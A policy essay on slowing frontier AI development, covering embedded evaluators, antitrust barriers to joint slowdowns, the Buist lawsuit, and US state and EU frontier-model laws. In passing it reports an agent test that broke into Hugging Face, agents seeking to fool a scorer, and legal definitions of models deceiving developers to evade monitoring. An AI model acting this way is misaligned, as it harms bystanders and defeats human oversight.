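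In November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into alignment research and protecting its model weights. This is far short of a year or two, but Anthropic accepted the delay without waiting for its rivals, a step its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer commits it to in most circumstances. Outsiders can't easily judge the delay's value, because only Anthropic knows when the run would otherwise have started.

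### Evaluators inside the lab

Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Labs already publish long reports on their own models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

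Inspection during development matters because outsiders have usually tested models only just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier. Pre-release tests also don't show whether a company's monitors are switched on. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the inspections itself, but the facts of the July attack support the conclusion.

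Anthropic started giving outside evaluators employee-like access in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced this access for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR staff now have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR meets a stricter standard of independence than Accenture, which also makes money by helping businesses adopt Claude.

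The four assessors in OpenAI's November pilot include Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose well but has not kept Altman's promise to match Anthropic, because the assessors lack employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, so wider access may follow. The accord does not require its other signatories to embed assessors.

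### Inspection without penalties

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that the government requires those supervisors, and that banks take them seriously because they risk large fines. Without that threat, he argues, companies capture their monitors. He expects embedded evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

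Pay is part of Karpf's argument. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and that one who earns as much will probably be paid by people invested in Anthropic. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

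Anthropic's rule against holding equity addresses only a small part of this problem, because it does not restrict where evaluators work next. A waiting period before evaluators could join a lab they had assessed would help more, and so would paying them from a common fund, as in the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

Karpf and Amodei disagree less than it seems about whether inspection should have legal force. Amodei asked governments from the start to require other labs to admit evaluators, and he made this one of his principles for legislation in his November essay. They differ more about how much voluntary inspection can achieve before a law exists. It would achieve little if labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could be enough to make them hold back if they are in an assurance game.

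Regulators also have to use their legal powers. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if labs don't give the findings much weight in their decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer, and publish the results. For instance, a lab could claim that its current model stays within its authorised task, and agree not to start the next training run until evaluators had confirmed the claim.

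Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a more basic complaint, calling even the best practice that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, the world would still be in danger even if evaluators confirmed that every lab was keeping its promises. Amodei answers that careful work can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

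### What outsiders still cannot see

Outsiders know least about the most capable models. Anthropic already uses its November model internally, and it scored almost seven points higher than anything the company sells, but the public has only two numbers for it. If such models speed up research, the important decisions about pace are made before anyone outside can try the models.

Outsiders can't repeat the loss measurements either, since the labs keep the models and much of the data private. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could partly result from how the company measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample was small. For example, recent models might score better because they were trained on more code, which OpenAI used as the test. This is less likely to matter because Ivanov found that perplexities on code and on ordinary web text gave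 much the same results for downloadable models.

METR's staff can see some information that the public can't, but readers of their reports will not know what Anthropic has asked METR to remove. An evaluator could partly solve this by publishing the number of redactions, the reason for each, and whether any of them changes its conclusions.

### Agreements between states

A limit that binds only American labs might let Chinese ones catch up. Amodei describes several levels of agreement between governments, which ABC News lists from easiest to hardest. The easiest would be to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

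Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He says each country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". The comparison is imperfect because a country can hide a training run more easily than a missile silo. Amodei would also keep American export controls on advanced chips. These controls may preserve the lead that lets American labs slow down, but they could also make China suspect that a proposed limit is meant to hold it back.

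Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. So far governments have done less. The same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If agents like OpenAI's had broken into a Chinese company, a hotline could have helped the two governments quickly establish that it was an accident.

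Governments cannot use a hotline to check whether the other country is training a more powerful model. They could look for large data centres, which are hard to hide, but they could not learn a foreign model's perplexity without access to the model. Better algorithms are also making the search harder. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 12 days.

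## Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Even if rival labs agreed on how to measure a limit on AI progress and inspect for compliance, their lawyers might tell them the agreement is illegal. American antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from deciding together how much to produce, and a joint decision to improve products more slowly looks very similar.

### What counts as an agreement

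Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It applies only when separate companies agree, so a lab that decides alone to stop training does not break it, however long the pause lasts.

Companies can form an agreement under antitrust law without signing anything, but behaving alike isn't enough. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), customers sued regional telephone companies that had all stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for staying away. So if Anthropic slows down hoping that OpenAI will follow, and OpenAI does, that alone is not an agreement.

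Openly inviting rivals to slow down is riskier. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He asked them to require a minimum ticket price at cinemas that showed their films after the first run. They largely went along, and nobody proved that they had discussed it with each other. The Court held that accepting an invitation to join a common plan could be enough to establish an illegal conspiracy. A lab may announce that it will slow down if its rivals do, as Anthropic has, but the rivals' replies could turn its policy into a shared plan.

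### How courts judge an agreement

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal *per se*, meaning they consider no justification. The main examples are fixing prices, dividing up markets and limiting output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants must then show that it also helped competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit.

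Suppose four labs agreed to test every new model for six weeks before selling it, and a court judged the agreement under the rule of reason. Customers would complain that each model reached them six weeks late. The labs could answer that a tested model is more reliable and so worth more. The customers might reply that each lab could publish its test results and let buyers choose.

The strongest reason for a slowdown is that it would protect bystanders as well as customers. Hugging Face, for example, was a bystander harmed by OpenAI's July test. This reason fits badly into these steps because courts mostly count benefits to buyers.

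The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general and customers can sue too, and customers who win receive three times their losses.

### From incident reports to an agreed pace

Sharing incident reports carries little antitrust risk. If OpenAI explained to Anthropic how its agents had built their message board, both labs could guard against a repeat, and neither would sell less. The Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information in 2014, and Congress passed an antitrust exemption for it the following year. Felstead thinks most joint safety work, including tests of each other's models, would probably survive a challenge. The risk would come from commercial details in the reports, such as a planned price or release date.

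Agreeing on common safety tests also carries fairly little antitrust risk if the labs choose the tests on technical merit. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), by contrast, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to pack a meeting of the association that writes America's model electrical code. The recruits narrowly voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court held that the leading maker of steel conduit could be liable. A lab that steered a shared test towards its rivals' weaknesses would run a similar risk.

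A joint threshold for holding back a model carries more antitrust risk. One lab can make the promise about authorised tasks without that risk, but labs that make it to one another are agreeing to withhold products. An independent body could instead publish a test and a pass mark and let each lab decide whether to follow them. That would be easier to defend in court, but no lab could rely on the others to follow them.

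An agreement to slow down is the hardest kind to defend. The Justice Department challenged something similar in 1969, when it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. Labs would say that their delay protects the public, whereas the carmakers' alleged delay left the air dirtier, but both cases involve competitors holding back research together.

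### Felstead's warning

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) analysed the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett had proposed. It appeared in June 2026, about two and a half months before the labs' leaders endorsed a slower pace. Felstead sees little antitrust risk if each lab decides for itself to pause under public pressure. A formal agreement could be illegal per se, because the labs would be promising to limit supply. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product.

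According to Felstead, a pause needs commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, but these same features prove that an agreement exists. A vague promise is safer in court but gives rivals less reason to trust it. In assurance-game terms, antitrust law makes it legally risky for a lab to obtain the evidence that would persuade it to hold back.

The per se rule might not apply to a joint pause. Courts sometimes avoid the rule when an arrangement is unfamiliar to them, or when a product could not exist without some cooperation. College football, for example, needs agreed rules. AI models don't need a joint pause to exist, so the labs would have to argue mostly that their agreement is unfamiliar to courts.

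OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence raises the same problem. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it also promised to assist the rival. The two companies would need to arrange the assistance together, and a court might see the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

### The engineers who said that competition was dangerous

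In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members. Its code of ethics forbade members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would push engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Justice Department sued, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society.

Congress had already chosen competition, so a court applying the rule of reason could ask only whether the ban promoted or suppressed competition. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether price competition would make buildings less safe. It called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

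The decision weakens the position of labs that want to agree on a pace, because they would make much the same argument, that competitors should compete less because competition makes everyone cut corners. Showing that they sincerely fear a disaster would not help them much. The decision would also limit what a future profession of AI engineers could put in its code of ethics. The Court left room for ethical rules that help a market work, so a duty to report test results honestly would be much safer legally than a ban on training models too quickly.

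A court could distinguish a pause from the engineers' ban. The ban covered every project, simple or complicated, while a pause could be limited to a model that had failed a test. Engineers also worked under state licensing boards and building codes, so the public had other protection. Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient because an AI catastrophe would largely harm people who had no part in any transaction.

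In United States v. Brown University (1993), a federal appeals court showed some flexibility toward an agreement among the Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to give financial aid only according to need. The court told the trial judge to consider the claim that the agreement opened the universities to more students. But the universities were charities, and a company that has just sold shares to the public would struggle to present itself as one.

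### The lawsuit of 18 September 2026

Six days after the four leaders' statements, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California. They are from Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. They argue that the alleged agreement would make AI improve more slowly than it would under competition, so subscribers would get less for their money. They want triple damages and an order against the agreement.

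Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed a few days later that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Eastman (2026), in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*, notes that the plaintiffs say the coordination began months before September.

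The plaintiffs don't accuse the labs of inventing the danger, and under the ruling in the engineers' case they don't need to. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between technology companies control its safety.

Public statements can support an antitrust case. In 2015 passengers accused four US airlines of agreeing to limit the number of seats, partly because executives had publicly praised "capacity discipline". A judge allowed the case to proceed. Southwest later settled for $15 million and American for $45 million, both without admitting wrongdoing.

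But the airlines' passengers could cite seats and fares, whereas the AI leaders named no limit or date, and each could have been describing a policy he hoped the government would adopt. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, but OpenAI's August pause came before the alleged deal, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in November. What the labs discussed during Lehane's weeks of joint work may matter most. If they were discussing safety tests, the case looks weak, but notes of a conversation about when to train the next model would make it much stronger.

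The possible damages are large, but a lab that really feared a catastrophe could afford them. Suppose 20 million Americans pay $20 a month, and a court decides that slower progress cost each of them 5% of that. The loss would be $240 million a year, or $720 million after tripling, and any one of the four companies could have to pay all of it. An order forbidding the labs to coordinate would be a bigger obstacle than the damages.

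As of early December 2026, there was no news of a ruling. A court can take many months just to decide whether a complaint like this may proceed.

### Ways to make cooperation lawful

| Route | Who has to act | Does it protect against private lawsuits? | Could it cover an agreed slower pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitioning the government | The labs | Yes, for the request itself | No |
| Review letter | Justice Department | No | Only by stating the department's own intentions |
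| Registered research venture | The labs | Partly | Not under the present law |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The president and attorney general | Yes | Possibly |
| Exemption | Congress | Yes, if Congress says so | If Congress words it broadly enough |
| Law requiring a pause | Congress | Yes | Yes |

Antitrust law lets competitors lobby together for almost any law, even one that hurts their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, after truckers sued railroads over a joint campaign for laws against trucking. Labs can therefore ask together for a mandatory slowdown, but they can't rely on this protection if they start slowing down together while they wait for an answer.

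A company can request a review letter by describing a plan to the Justice Department and asking whether it would sue. The department may say yes, say no or decline to answer. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and does not stop states or customers from suing. It would still be useful, because only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Felstead suggests that labs may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would increase uncertainty and might draw an investigation.

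**A research venture.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, which in the example above would be $240 million instead of $720 million. Labs could design tests together under the Act. But it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, and generally those that restrict a partner's other research, so it would not cover a pause. Standard-setting bodies get similar protection, but the companies that take part in them do not. Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow pauses that are transparent, time-limited, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

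Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to support national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. In 2020 the government used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Felstead mentions Section 708 only as a subject for future work, but it may be the best existing route to an agreed pace of AI development because it needs no new statute. However, this would be an odd use of a law designed largely to increase production. The president would also have to be willing to use it, and Fortune reports that Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

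Congress could exempt certain kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. The Law Reform Institute has drafted another, which would protect companies that share information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. Its wording fits sharing an incident report much better than promising not to train a model. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

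### Does the work have to wait for a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the labs, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

Both can be right, because they may have different work in mind. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Labs can share incident reports and tests today, and each can admit embedded evaluators on its own. Altman's position is reasonable for that kind of work, but it would be reckless legal advice for labs planning a private agreement to adopt the capability limits that he and Brockman proposed in November.

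Amodei's request may be too narrow for his own plan, because a waiver that covered only conversations would let labs discuss a common limit but might not let them adopt one. The agencies can also promise only that they won't sue; customers and states could still sue under the Sherman Act. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. For the same reason, the president's support for the White House accord would not protect its signatories if they privately added a speed limit to it.

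The plaintiffs in *Buist* use both men's remarks against them, presenting Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky and Altman's decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. This seems unfair to Amodei, since a careful company would ask about an unclear law even if it expected a favourable answer. If courts accept the argument, labs will have a reason to stop asking about unclear laws.

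### What the antitrust agencies have said

In 2000, the agencies published joint guidelines on how they would judge collaborations between competitors. They said they would normally not challenge some collaborations, such as those whose members had a combined market share of no more than 20%, which the leading labs together would probably exceed. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over the objection of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. They have since opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect safety work by AI labs.

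Ferguson nonetheless doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", implying that the leading labs want to keep newcomers out.

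Suspicion of the labs' motives is partly justified, because an agreed limit would protect today's leaders from a faster rival and save them money on training. But a lab can consistently want both binding regulation and an exemption until that regulation takes effect. The antitrust agencies could test the labs' sincerity by offering legal protection only for limits that are set by an independent body, expire after a few months and leave the labs competing on price.

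### European law

American labs also sell in the European Union, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and looser "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, so an agreement that limits only technical development can be illegal. Unlike the Sherman Act, however, Article 101 exempts an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement under this exemption between makers of washing machines to stop selling their least efficient models,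 counting the environmental benefits as well as customers' savings on electricity. Labs that agreed to withhold models that failed a safety test could make a similar case. A general slowdown would be harder to defend, because the labs would have to show that consumers gained from waiting longer for better models.

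## Laws that make safety promises binding

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make a lab publish its safety promises and punish it for breaking them. No American law on frontier models requires developers to stop at a specified point, though such a law would remove the antitrust problem.

### How a promise becomes a duty

The first of these was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

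A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe, the safeguards that follow, the security of model weights and the risks of models the company uses only internally. The words "comply with" matter most because they make it illegal for a lab to ignore its own framework. If a lab's framework contained the promise about authorised tasks and the lab trained a stronger model without the evidence, California's attorney general could sue for a fine.

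The lab also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework, though honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another schedule it chooses.

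Labs have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

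OpenAI's July attack injured nobody, so only the fourth kind could apply. Agents looked for ways to fool a scorer, but OpenAI could argue that this did not make a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI noticed the breach on 19 July, so if the attack counted, the company had until 3 August to report it. Under the 72-hour limit in the New York and Illinois laws, the deadline would have been 22 July.

### Three states with one template

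California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since used it as a model. New York's legislature approved a different bill in 2025, but lawmakers then replaced much of its text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Illinois followed in July 2026.

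| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue at which full duties begin | $500 million | Same | Same |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
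| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a regulator that can develop the rules. This regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, may require further reports without a new statute. A large developer may not build or run a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs.

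Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". The developer must then publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. These protections are useful, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before researchers changed the system there.

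The fines are tiny for companies of this size. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A lawsuit by the state would probably harm a lab more by damaging its reputation, and for a listed company it could also lead to claims from shareholders.

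A bigger problem is that these laws may not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, because those models fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and far larger fines. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "systemic risk". Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

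These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in turnover, the limit would be almost $2 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which no official can do under the three state laws.

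Because Article 55 is so general, the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, which appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they are obeying the Act, while others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

As under California's law, signatories write their own safety frameworks, but the code gives them less freedom over the contents. They must consider four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also set criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and may develop, release or use a model only if its risks meet those criteria. This is the closest current law comes to the promise about authorised tasks, although each company still proposes its own criteria.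 The Act also exempts much of the research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far it would apply to a test like OpenAI's in July.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The National Law Review reported that these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses such as screening job applicants, and the later one is for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

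### When a company writes its own rules

SB 53 requires a lab to have thresholds but lets the lab choose them without official approval. A framework could promise only to "carefully consider" whether a model stays within its task before training it further. The lab could then consider a bad test result and continue training without breaking the law. Illinois's auditors would check only whether a lab is following its framework, not whether the framework is adequate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave the published frameworks low marks in 2025, and the state laws do not require companies to raise their scores.

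The laws may encourage companies to make vaguer promises, since the state can now fine them for breaking definite ones. The laws also may not cover every definite promise a company makes. For example, if courts treat only OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework as binding, the more ambitious promises in its Preparedness Framework would remain voluntary.

Under SB 53, a lab can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its training pledge in February 2026, and it did not prevent this.

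A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. There was a reasonable case for starting small, because nobody knew in 2024 what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have produced useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. That argument is weaker by late 2026, and New York's new office could begin by requiring labs to state which test results would stop a training run.

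### SB 53 in its first year

Anthropic published a compliance framework shortly before the law took effect, and OpenAI published its own in May. Outsiders can read these frameworks, but they find it harder to see whether the labs follow them.

In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself under OpenAI's own framework, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules can also be the first to interpret them, and an attorney general who disagreed would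 have to persuade a court that the company was wrong.

As of early December 2026, there was no news of a fine or a lawsuit under SB 53. Labs may be obeying the law, or the state may lack the staff or the evidence to challenge them. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the July attack. California must start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027, which should at least show whether labs have reported anything.

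### Power to block a model

Anthropic had supported all three state laws, but in June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. A government agency or licensed private testers would examine each powerful model for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

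Aviation shows how safe a dangerous technology can become under regulation, but it also shows the risk of relying on a company to help certify its own product. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they understood the aircraft better than officials did. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would depend even more on the labs' expertise, and it would not have decades of accepted tests to draw on, as the FAA does.

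In November he went further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five elements that Amodei wants in any federal law:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks whenever it begins training a new frontier model or starts using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. **Mandatory testing.** Agencies or licensed testers examine each frontier model, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
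3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** One option is a compulsory version of the cooling-off period that Amodei had already suggested.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The most important change since June is that the government would also be able to block training and internal use. This could make the promise about authorised tasks enforceable, because an official could stop the next training run until the lab produced its evidence. But an official could also use that power to punish a company the government disliked, so Amodei wants a defined procedure that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

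Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day cooling-off period for its own models. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the essay received a "chilly reception" outside the company.

### Supervised self-regulation

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum by an author called Mark proposes borrowing a regulatory model from finance. American stock exchanges write and enforce rules for their members, and so does the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises both. Brokers generally have to join FINRA to deal with the public, so expulsion can end their business.

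Under Mark's plan, each lab would have a seat on the board of a similar body, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. Technical committees would include researchers on loan from the labs. The body could require expert testing before a release, and industry funding would let it pay salaries that a government agency can't.

Unlike voluntary pledges, a law could require AI developers to join an industry body, and supervision by a government agency might protect the members from antitrust claims. In Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange (1975), the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to fixed brokerage commissions because Congress had put them under the Securities and Exchange Commission's supervision. A common rule on training could have similar protection if Congress wrote the supervision into law.

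Mark acknowledges that capture would be a serious danger, but points out that labs already influence policy through lobbying that the public can't see. The small number of frontier labs would also be a problem. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so no single broker matters much to it, but with only half a dozen frontier labs, each company on the board would be voting on rules for its closest rivals. Hassabis's proposed industry-funded standards body would face the same problem. A majority of independent directors would help, but Mark leaves the details of governance for later work.

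### Senator Sanders's ban

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on building new AI data centres until Congress had passed safeguards. Inspectors could check compliance with the ban much more easily than they could check a model's behaviour. But labs could go on training in the data centres they already have, and the ban would favour companies that had already built theirs.

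Some members of Congress have suggested banning superintelligence itself, which would address the danger more directly. Such a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and the labs cannot yet agree on how to measure much smaller advances.

### Congress and the states

Federal legislation has advanced much less than the state laws. The leading bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026 with support from both parties. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any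 bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

The hardest question is whether federal law should override state laws, which is called preemption. Companies dislike following several sets of rules, and the Trump administration opposes state laws on AI developers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI regulation that offered no federal rules in return. Later proposals have offered some. An early draft of Obernolte's plan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act would also replace the three states' rules on frontier models.

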